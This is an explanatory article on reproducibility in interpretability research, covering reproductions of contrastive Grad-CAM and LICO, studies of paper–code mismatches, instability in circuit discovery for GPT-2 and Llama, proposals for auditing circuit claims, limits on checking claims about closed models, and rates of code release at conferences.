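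The other experiments needed a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Eriksson and colleagues had to make many assumptions about its training until they found some of the fine-tuning code in a public repository that the paper didn't link to. The code helped them choose the training settings and showed that Wang and Wang had used a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network during training. The paper didn't mention this, so someone relying on it alone could have used the plain version and explained a different network without knowing it.

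### Which claims held

The pixel experiment supported the original claim on nine networks. Changing pixels according to the contrastive heatmap raised the probability and the accuracy, while using the ordinary gradient mainly raised the class score. The exact numbers differed from the published ones, probably because the reviewers downloaded newer weights for the same networks.

In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues kept only the parts of a bird photograph that a heatmap marked as positive or negative for a class, and blurred the rest. They used photographs whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, and measured how the network divided its probability between the top two classes. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM without the final ReLU, which Wang and Wang left out so that the heatmap could show evidence against a class.

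| | Whole photograph | Positive parts, ordinary | Positive parts, contrastive | Negative parts, ordinary | Negative parts, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the evidence against the second class should lower that class's share. With the ordinary heatmap, the share rose from 0.288 to 0.402, but with the contrastive heatmap it fell to 0.199. The original paper reported the same pattern.

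The reviewers point out, however, that this result is hardly surprising, because the tests measure the probability and the contrastive heatmap is the one computed from it. Reproducing the numbers confirms that Wang and Wang reported them correctly but adds little evidence that the heatmaps explain the network better. The advantage also shrinks when one class dominates. For photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive parts gave 0.979 with the contrastive heatmap and 0.981 with the ordinary one.

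Eriksson and colleagues also count their tests with other explanation methods and networks as support for the claim that the idea transfers easily, which seems generous. The idea worked directly with XGradCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. With FullGrad, another gradient method, every heatmap was entirely negative until the team rescaled it. With Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, most heatmaps seemed unrelated to the image, and the team selected the few good examples they show. A different method for transformers gave better results.

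The new heatmaps did not match the published ones. Wang and Wang had written that ordinary heatmaps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but in Eriksson and colleagues' main examples, the negative areas of the ordinary Grad-CAM maps were always larger. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but couldn't check because the paper didn't describe the procedure. They had also retrained the network and used other photographs, since the original ones fell below the 0.1 threshold in their version. Retraining alone can change a heatmap, but a reversal in every main example suggests a more systematic cause, such as a ReLU step left in the original program or a different colour scale. Checking the drawing code would probably settle the question in minutes.

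### Training a classifier with language

Yiming Lei and colleagues introduced LICO in 2023 to train image classifiers so that existing methods such as Grad-CAM explain them better. They reasoned that an ordinary class label carries little meaning, since "cat" is as different from "dog" as from "lorry". LICO therefore compares the classifier's internal features with the output of a pretrained text encoder, which turns text into vectors and places related meanings close together.

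For each class, the text encoder receives a prompt made of the class name and several context tokens. These tokens are vectors that training adjusts, not actual words. LICO then adds two terms to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}$$

The manifold-matching loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MM}}$ compares distances within a batch. If two prompts are close together, the features of their images should be close together too. The optimal-transport loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}$ matches individual feature maps of an image (the grids from which Grad-CAM builds its heatmap) with individual tokens of the prompt.

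In *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* (2024), Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested whether LICO improves explanations, whether it improves accuracy, and whether it helps more when there are more classes. At first the public repository lacked the code. They emailed Lei and colleagues, who then posted some of it, but the training loop, the manifold-matching loss and two of the network designs were still missing. The LICO paper also didn't give the depth and width of some networks and referred readers to another paper's setup.

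### A loss with nothing to match

In the posted code, the optimal-transport loss differed from its description. A small example shows how it should work. Suppose an image has two feature maps, the prompt has two tokens, and the distances between them are as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Map B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each map carries half of the total weight, and each token can receive half. The lowest-cost plan sends A to token 1 and B to token 2, with a cost of $\tfrac12(0.1)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.15$. The opposite plan has a cost of 0.85. Training lowers the cost further by moving each map closer to its assigned token, so different maps should end up representing different parts of the prompt.

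The posted code instead reduced each prompt to a single vector, taken from its last token. If map A is 0.5 away from that vector and map B is 0.6 away, both have to send all their weight to it, so the cost is always 0.55. Training then has no matching to optimise and pulls every map towards the same point. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the mismatch makes the loss meaningless. The term would still influence training, but it can't link feature maps to particular tokens, which was its purpose.

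The code also gives each class its own context tokens, whereas in the paper all classes share the same ones and only the class name changes. With the 12 context tokens that worked best in the original experiments, a classifier with 100 classes would learn 1,200 tokens instead of 12. Separate contexts also let training move the prompt for one class without moving the others, so the distances between prompts may depend less on what the class names mean.

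Fletcher and colleagues also noticed a possible weakness in LICO's design. The manifold-matching loss turns distances into shares using a setting $\tau$, which LICO adjusts during training. If two images are at a distance of 2, a $\tau$ of 1 gives each image a share of 0.88 with itself and 0.12 with the other, while a $\tau$ of 100 gives 0.505 and 0.495. As $\tau$ grows, the shares become equal for both images and prompts, and the loss falls to zero even if the features haven't improved. But when the team fixed $\tau$ at 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy barely changed and the explanation scores mostly fell, so this weakness probably doesn't explain the failed reproduction.

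### What the Amsterdam team could confirm

The accuracy results below are averages over three seeds, except those for ImageNet, where the team trained each network once on 20% of the photographs. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary training | With LICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.9 ± 0.13 | 93.6 ± 0.29 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 87.3 ± 0.74 | 86.8 ± 1.58 |
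| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.1 ± 0.66 | 77.3 ± 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 images | 100 | 28.5 ± 0.39 | 18.6 ± 1.64 |
| ImageNet, 20% | 1,000 | 49.75 | 48.18 |

Fletcher and colleagues write that LICO lowers accuracy slightly on every dataset. With three seeds, the differences on CIFAR-10, Imagenette and the full CIFAR-100 are too small to show a real decrease, but they show no improvement either, and LICO did no better with more classes. The ten-point drop with only 2,500 images is much too large to be seed noise. Lei and colleagues had reported that LICO helps most when data are scarce, and Fletcher and colleagues suspect that the original team did something in this setting that its paper doesn't describe.

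The team scored the explanations by taking the insertion score, which Bansal and colleagues also used for LIME, and subtracting a deletion score, which measures how slowly the class score falls as a program removes the highlighted pixels. LICO improved this difference in two of 11 combinations of dataset and explanation method, both on CIFAR-10, and lowered it in the other nine. The overlap between Grad-CAM heatmaps and the outline of the object also fell, from 0.185 to 0.141. This is weaker evidence, because a classifier may use the background, and an accurate heatmap would then fall outside the outline.

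As in the original paper, training with manifold matching alone gave better accuracy than training with optimal transport alone (88.0% against 83.8% on Imagenette, with smaller gaps elsewhere). But combining the two losses gave worse accuracy than manifold matching alone, whereas Lei and colleagues had found the combination best. In a separate search on CIFAR-100, accuracy tended to fall as the team gave the optimal-transport loss more weight, which suggests that much of the problem lies in that loss. Fletcher and colleagues tried the posted code, then corrected the mismatch by rewriting the loss from scratch as the paper describes it, but neither version gave the published results.

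They acknowledge that their program may still differ from the one Lei and colleagues used, and conclude only that the paper is not reproducible from the existing text and code. Their own report also has a small inconsistency, with an 18-layer network for ImageNet in the description of the setup and a 50-layer one in the caption of the accuracy table. They published their code, so readers can check which is right.

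### What the incomplete code revealed

When asked, Wang and Wang supplied the correct $\varepsilon$. Lei and colleagues posted code after the first email but sent no written reply in more than four weeks. Neither reproduction report includes a response from the original authors, so readers have only the reviewers' account of the disagreements.

The reviewers had to guess at details missing from Wang and Wang's paper. They discovered the wrong $\varepsilon$ only by asking and the missing batch normalisation only by finding some code. The difference between the heatmaps is still unexplained. With LICO, outsiders could identify a specific operation that reduces a prompt to one vector and show that it contradicts the paper's text. This finding doesn't depend on their own program being correct, and anyone can check it.

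But it doesn't show which version produced the published results. Lei and colleagues may have run the posted code and described it inaccurately, or run a different program and posted an older or simplified one. Saved logs with the exact version of the code could show which happened.

These two cases also don't show that code makes reproduction less likely. The contrastive method is a small change to a standard calculation, which a reader can check on paper, while LICO requires a new training procedure with two extra losses. Judging the effect of code requires a larger sample.

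### Twenty-two attempts on highly cited papers

Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers in a study published at the AAAI conference in 2025. They chose the ten most cited empirical papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then excluded eight of the 30 because they could not get the necessary data or hardware. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the original authors. Many papers contain several experiments, so the table groups papers by how many of the completed experiments agreed with the original.

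| Publicly available | Papers | All agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Gundersen and colleagues count both "all agreed" and "some agreed" as success. By that count, they succeeded with six of the seven papers that had code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that had only data (33%). Their preprint described the 33% as five out of ten studies, which would be 50%. Ten is the number of data-only papers for which they got any result. The published version corrects the text to 15, which matches the table.

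This definition of success is generous. One paper with ten experiments counts as fully reproduced because the team completed only one of them, and its result agreed with the original. Another, with 68 experiments, counts as partly reproduced because about one of the eight completed experiments agreed. If success requires all completed experiments to agree, five of the seven papers with shared code (71%) were reproduced, compared with one of the 15 without it (7%), so the advantage of shared code doesn't depend on the generous definition.

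The sample is still very small. If sharing code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 86% against 33% in about 6% of such samples. With the stricter count, the figure is about 0.4%. Gundersen and colleagues also chose highly cited papers rather than a random sample. These papers are probably better documented than most, and all of them predate the checklists that conferences now use. Teams that share code may also be more careful in other ways, which would make the code look more useful than it is. The 40-hour limit matters too, because a second team with only the data has to write the whole program in that time.

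The sample includes a well-known 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus on visualising what convolutional networks learn. Its data was public, but the team had no usable code and got no results from any of the paper's 20 experiments within the 40 hours.

Gundersen and colleagues also found that shared code helped even when it was incomplete. In five papers, the code covered the method but not the experiments, and only one of the attempts to reproduce them failed. Problems with data were more serious, and every attempt affected by them failed. In five papers, the dataset online didn't match the one described, and in four the authors hadn't explained how they split the data for training and testing. LICO shows that partial code is not always enough, although more code wouldn't have helped if the original claims were wrong.

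As Gundersen and colleagues note, the code may also fail to implement the method in the paper, so a team that runs it without reading it can reproduce the published number and still be wrong about what produced it.

### 238 contradictions between papers and code

In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches on a larger scale. Of the 742 papers that the machine learning conference ICML named Spotlights in 2026, 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical. They drew 50 of these at random, then excluded 14 that lacked necessary material, needed too much computing power or depended on closed models. The analysis covers 1,029 results from the main tables of the remaining 36 papers.

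AI agents, here language models that can read files and run programs on their own, first listed what each paper said about an experiment and then looked for the matching code. They recorded a contradiction only if the code did something other than what the paper explicitly stated. They put missing code and choices the paper didn't mention into separate categories. The agents recorded 238 contradictions, which affected 669 of the results, or about two-thirds.

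The most common contradictions between paper and code concerned training settings (41), the loss or other objective (41), data (40) and network architecture (33). One paper gives the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, as 0.0001, but its released code uses 0.001. Another describes a distance as unsquared, but its code squares it, which changes how strongly training corrects large errors. LICO's optimal-transport loss would belong in the same category. The agents found at least one such contradiction in 22 of the 36 papers.

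No human has validated these findings. The agents may have misread a paper or overlooked a setting that another file changes. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the counts as error rates, and they didn't measure how much each contradiction affects the results.

Another part of the study suggests that many of the contradictions are harmless or mistaken. Five people, with help from coding agents, separately reproduced each result, following the paper wherever it conflicted with the code. The 1,029 results are those whose published numbers were compatible with theirs. But this selection excludes the cases where a contradiction is most likely to matter. Wang and colleagues started with 1,463 results. Of these, 183 gave incompatible numbers, and 186 could not be reproduced because material was missing or the code was faulty. Most of the other 65 excluded results needed more computing power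 or access than was available.

At least four of the 36 papers are about interpretability. Four agents tried to reproduce these papers' results, first from the released code and then from a package in which another agent had repaired the code and added installation instructions, scripts and a guide. The next table shows how many results they could reproduce each way.

| Subject of the paper | Results | From the released code | From the repaired package |
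|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of single neurons | 21 | 0 to 14 | 6 to 20 |
| Models that predict through named concepts | 22 | 10 to 22 | 22 |
| Visualising the features of image models | 12 | 2 to 11 | 9 to 12 |
| Breaking a model's output into the effects of its inputs | 82 | 62 to 80 | 75 to 81 |

People had already reproduced all 137 results, so the failures show how much reproduction still depended on filling gaps. For example, one result in the paper on named concepts is the distance between learned formulas and the correct ones. The paper doesn't specify how to combine the distances for several formulas, and the code doesn't include the program that produced the table. One agent added the four distances and reported 60, while the repaired package specifies their average, 15.

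Released code can also fail to reproduce a published number that is sound. In a paper on shrinking neural networks, the released code gives all 10,000 test photographs the same label unless someone first sorts them into folders by class. An agent that ran the code as released got an error measure of 8.898. After the labels were fixed, it got 2.288, close to the published 2.303. The authors had probably sorted the photographs on their own machine and left that step out of the release.

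## Circuit explanations tested with other analysis choices

Outside teams such as Fletcher and colleagues try to follow the original procedure and count any departure from it as a problem. An auditor deliberately changes a choice that the researchers could reasonably have made differently, reruns the analysis and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Circuits suit this test because finding one involves a long series of choices.

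### How to find a circuit

Indirect object identification is a standard task in circuit research. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", a language model should continue with "Anna". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, worked out by hand. Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and one MLP, which processes each word separately. Every head and MLP can pass its results to later heads and MLPs, and each such connection is called an edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a circuit is usually a small subset of them.

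Automatic methods look for that subset in five steps:

| Step | In the example | Choices an auditor must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose prompts | Pair the sentence with a corrupted copy in which a third person gives the ball | Wording, number and selection of prompts; type of corruption |
| 2. Replace activations | Run the original sentence, but give one edge the value it has in the corrupted copy | Corrupted values, averages or zeros as replacements |
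| 3. Score the edges | Record how far the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom" falls | Output measure; exact or approximate scores; mean or median over prompts |
| 4. Apply a threshold | Keep the edges with the largest scores | Cut-off or number of edges |
| 5. Test the circuit | Replace the activations on all other edges and see whether the model still prefers "Anna" | Measure of success; keeping single edges or whole components |

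Scoring every edge exactly takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Many researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of replacing an activation $a$ from the gradient of the output measure $M$:

$$\text{score} \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{original}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

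The usual measure in the last step is faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{original}) - M(\text{corrupted})}{M_{\text{model}}(\text{original}) - M(\text{corrupted})}$$

Suppose the model scores "Anna" 4 points above "Tom" on the original sentence and gives both names the same score on the corrupted one. If "Anna" leads by 3.6 points with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.

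### One task analysed 15,840 ways

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied these choices for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. (Hwang and colleagues' SHAP study has a similar title but is unrelated.) Mahale searched for new circuits with automatic methods from a public software library, rather than testing the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had published.

The study varied the objective used to score edges (seven options), the replacement scheme (seven), the type of corruption (four), the measure of success (four), the threshold (three), the prompt wording (two) and the seed that selects the prompts (five). Mahale counted an option as defensible if it came from a published implementation, and fixed the plan in a public repository before the main run. The type of corruption doesn't apply to two of the replacement schemes, which don't use corrupted prompts,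 so the plan came to 18,480 combinations. Every run with one of the scoring objectives crashed inside the library's own code, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold rule in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 produced one.

To decide whether the conclusion changed, Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The statement gives the location of most of the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. For example, if ten analyses gave the same size class, but six placed the circuit in early layers and four in late ones, 24 of the 45 pairs would differ, a flip rate of 53%.

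The actual flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, from 28.5%. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large majority of analyses agree on it, and even the most lenient version of this rule requires 80%. Holding one choice constant did not help much:

| Choice held constant | Flip rate |
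|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Replacement scheme | 70.1% |
| Scoring objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

A paper that carefully reports its seed would thus have fixed the least important item on the list.

The 73.2% partly reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges of the same sizes. The rate for circuits was between 34% and 58% for sizes from 10 to 2,000 edges, but zero at 10,000 edges, probably because so large a circuit touches nearly every component. About half of the equal-sized pairs had 10 edges per circuit, with a flip rate of 45%, and more than a third had 10,000.

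More seriously, many of these circuits don't work. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits were apparently choosing between the two names at random. A third of the 7,561 circuits have only 10 edges, and a competent analyst would discard a circuit that performs at chance instead of filing a statement about it. Mahale tests whether each option is defensible separately, but not whether the combination reproduces the behaviour. The flip rate among circuits that pass a minimum accuracy would be more informative.

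Mahale also calls 73.2% a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible options, but adding options could instead lower the rate by producing more of the common statements. The study covers one task and one model. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned a second test on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

### New prompts and new settings

The seed made little difference to Mahale's coarse statements, but the choice of prompts can still change which edges a circuit contains. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They studied three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. For each, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new sets, and repeated the circuit search on each set. They measured the overlap between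 two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original set | 0.561 | 44% |
| New sets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share 72% of their edges. Oddly, resampling changes the circuit more than new prompts do. This may be partly because a resampled set repeats some prompts and omits 37% of the originals on average, so it contains less information than a new set of the same size.

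Much of the instability comes from the edge scores. When Méloux and colleagues calculated these scores exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. When they approximated the scores with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

They also changed the settings while keeping the prompts fixed. One task was to complete a range of years with a later year. On this task, two settings for the instruction-trained Llama gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges but matched the model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts. An analyst therefore has no obvious reason to prefer one over the other. For indirect object identification, two settings gave circuits with only one edge in common, but both were poor explanations,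 since every circuit for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled sets is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. They also warn that instability doesn't prove several circuits are equally correct, because more data or better scoring might reduce the instability.

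Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that better scoring can make circuits from different prompt sets overlap more. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in two steps, first by 0.9 and then by 0.1, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 10 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient and gets 6. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step by its own gradient and gets $0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times 10 = 2.8$, which is closer to the actual change in the output. Across four sets of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those of EAP-IG, and often more.

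Rewording the prompts can also change the circuit. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues' figure of 0.799 for paraphrases doesn't contradict this, because they compared circuits averaged over whole prompt sets and did not paraphrase the agreement task. If a new wording leads to a different circuit, the model may handle the two wordings differently. The original circuit may then be right for its own template, and the paper should limit its claim to that template. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

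They consider a third kind of variance, between individual prompts, largely harmless. A circuit can have good average faithfulness but an extreme score on a single prompt. In one case, the score was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1. Such scores mostly occur when the model barely prefers one answer, because faithfulness is the circuit's preference divided by the model's. If the model's preference is 4 and the circuit's is 3.6, the gap is 0.4 and faithfulness is 0.9, which is 0.1 away from 1. If the preferences are 0.02 and 0.42, the gap is still 0.4, but faithfulness is 21, which is 20 away from 1. An auditor should therefore check the gap between the two preferences before concluding that a circuit fails on certain prompts.

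Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove instability from the circuit itself. They repeat the search on many random subsets of the prompts and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the results. If each subset omits a given prompt with probability $p$, they prove that, with high confidence, the decision to keep a component stays the same after up to

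$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or exchanged prompts. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, for example, the guarantee covers five changes. In language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at the same or higher accuracy. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different replacement scheme or measure of success, so an auditor still has to test those.

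### Different edges, same function

All these overlap figures compare lists of edges. A network may have several routes that do the same job, and a search that removes edges one at a time may keep a different route on each run. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits can therefore represent the same mechanism. Their argument resembles Gerasimov and colleagues' reply about SAE features that don't recur individually.

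One study used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". The researchers built separate prompt sets from rarer and more common words and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Even circuits from the same frequency band differed. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only 21% to 27% of a circuit's edges recurred in all three searches. But across the five models, circuits were on average about as accurate on test prompts from another search as on those from their own.

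Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges found for only one band to those common to all the bands. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. If the extra edges performed a computation specific to, for example, rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

The researchers trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, to show that their tests could detect a real difference. In six networks, disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule were of no use for the other.

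Their evidence from swapping internal states is weaker. When they moved the model's state at the last word from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the output usually followed the transplanted state. But they made the swap late in the network, where the state may already contain the finished answer, however the model computed it.

Mahale disagrees that the circuits in the GPT-2 study are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. Much of this disagreement must come from circuits that performed at chance. Yet kappa stayed below 0.05 even for larger circuits that agreed on up to 92% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so high agreement alone is weak evidence of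 a shared mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues' transfer tests are better evidence, at least for their copying task.

Whether a different set of edges refutes a paper depends on the paper's claim. An equally good circuit in late layers undermines a claim that the behaviour takes place in early ones. A claim that a model copies words by finding where they occurred earlier may still hold when the edges differ.

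Bayat Makou and colleagues also show that the last step of the analysis can make a circuit look much better than it is. Researchers often leave every connection from a selected component intact, including connections the search rejected. For the core common to all bands in the largest model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### What an auditor needs

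Each missing item rules out a particular check:

| Item | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | Replace any activation, and so search for a circuit or test one |
| Exact prompts, original and corrupted | Tell whether a different circuit comes from the method or from the prompts |
| Replacement scheme | Recompute the scores or repeat the final test under the same conditions |
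| Scoring settings and threshold | Rebuild the published circuit, or see how many edges only just qualified |
| Code for the measure of success | Find out whether a good or bad result comes from a detail such as the division in faithfulness |
| Raw scores for every edge and prompt | Resample the prompts or move the threshold without repeating the search |

A written description of the measure is not enough, because papers and their code often contradict each other. Raw scores are easy to share. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, they come to about 32 million numbers, or 130 megabytes. Even an auditor without the model's weights could average the scores over other selections of prompts and see which edges drop out, but could not test whether the resulting circuits work.

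Researchers should also release a record of failed analyses. In Mahale's study, the threshold rule discarded 78% of the analyses that used one measure of success and 0.3% of those that used another. As a result, the second measure accounts for 52% of the remaining circuits instead of the planned 25%, which readers know only because Mahale reports the discarded analyses.

Mahale suggests that anyone who files a circuit-based claim should list the defensible analysis options with a source for each, publish the rule for turning a circuit into a statement, and report how many analyses agree. A regulator then wouldn't have to decide which option is correct. But the company making the claim would write the list, and could raise the reported agreement by leaving out options that give a different result. Someone independent would therefore have to review the list.

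*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), published at the language-processing conference ACL, proposes a system for organising such reviews. It starts from two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same mechanism in contradictory ways. A third team later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to be able to find and settle such conflicts without waiting for another paper.

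Their proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform where anyone can post reruns, negative results and criticism of a paper at any time, since this material now tends to get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Researchers would then turn checks that prove useful into guidelines that would stay open to revision. Finally, auditors would trace each claim back to the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims it depends on, so readers could see what else is in doubt when one experiment fails.

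Lan and colleagues' example guidelines include running a method on a random model, trying several types of corrupted prompt, and testing on randomly chosen data instead of favourable cases. For corrupted prompts, they advise tracking how much the outcome varies, but they don't specify how much variation should lead researchers to reject a claim. Mahale's agreement threshold and Méloux and colleagues' limit of 0.8 are attempts to specify this. Lan and colleagues present the guidelines as a minimum and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform also depends on volunteers, and they report no trial showing that enough people would take part.

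### Claims about closed models

Volunteers can't change the replacement scheme in a model whose internals they can't access. This problem applies to the claims about Anthropic's model Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the company. The paper argues that language models have something that functions like the global workspace described in a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to that theory, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing remains automatic.

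Gurnee and colleagues draw their evidence from the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here describe how small changes in a model's internal activations affect its output. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* that the lens averages these effects over many contexts to identify concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting representations the J-space and locate them in a band of intermediate layers. An auditor would want to vary the contexts in the average, the limits of that band and the rule for what belongs to the J-space. All three changes require Claude's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish, and customers can't see Claude's activations.

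Anthropic did seek outside opinions, including one from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the two helped develop the version of the workspace theory that inspired much of the research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report exchanging several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Such exchanges can expose a weak argument or a missing control before publication, but they don't replace an independent run, in which the auditor chooses the analysis and sees every result.

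Outsiders can instead apply the lens to a model with public weights. This would replicate the finding on a new model rather than reproduce the original result. Seeing a similar set of representations there would show that the effect isn't peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's software, but it wouldn't confirm any number reported for Claude.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. The open model might be too small or have been trained differently, or the outsiders' program might differ from Anthropic's. The result would still count against the general claim about language models in the paper's title, but the claim about Claude could remain true.

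An open model is most useful for testing the lens itself. If the J-space in an open model changed substantially with the choice of contexts, readers would have good reason to ask for the same check on Claude. A stable result would be weaker evidence about Claude, because stability may not carry over to larger models. Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in Llama than in the much smaller GPT-2 small. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, the overlap between repeated searches fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest.

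Checking the original claim requires Anthropic's cooperation. If the company published raw scores for each context, outsiders could recompute the averages with some contexts left out. To test other choices, it would have to run analyses that an auditor specifies or give the auditor supervised access to the weights.

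## How often code is released and what conferences ask for

Outsiders can only audit what researchers release. To find out how much that is, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, looked for code in 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at five leading conferences, two on computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) and three on machine learning in general (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). There were too many papers to check by hand, so they used a language model for most of the checking.

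### From a link to a repository with code

A program first extracted every web address from a paper, together with the text around it. InternLM3, a small open language model, picked the address most likely to lead to the paper's own code. The program then tried to download the repository at that address. If the address led to a project page instead, the program searched the page for a link to a repository. The model then read the repository's description and files and recorded whether the repository included training code, test code and trained weights.

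The program started with 3,708 papers from ICLR 2025, and the model found a likely code link in 3,272 of them. The program could download 2,518 repositories, of which 1,964 contained training or test code. Most of the other links were dead, a few led to someone else's software, and some repositories contained only a short description. Counting links alone would have put the share of papers with code at 88% instead of 53%. Nobody ran the code, so the 53% figure shows only that the files exist.

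The next table gives shares of all accepted papers, calculated from the counts that Hicsonmez and colleagues published. The earlier edition of each conference is from 2024, except for ICCV, which takes place every two years.

| Conference | Training or test code, earlier edition | Training or test code, 2025 | Training code, earlier edition | Training code, 2025 | Trained weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
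| CVPR | 46.2% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 38.7% | 26.0% |
| ICCV | 47.9% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| ICLR | 52.2% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 21.9% |
| ICML | 43.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 15.9% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues found a clear decline in the share of papers with training or test code only at ICCV in 2025, although they write that code sharing declined markedly at all five conferences. The share fell by one to two percentage points at CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS, and rose slightly at ICML. The drop at ICLR disappears if the 119 papers that the program failed to download are left out.

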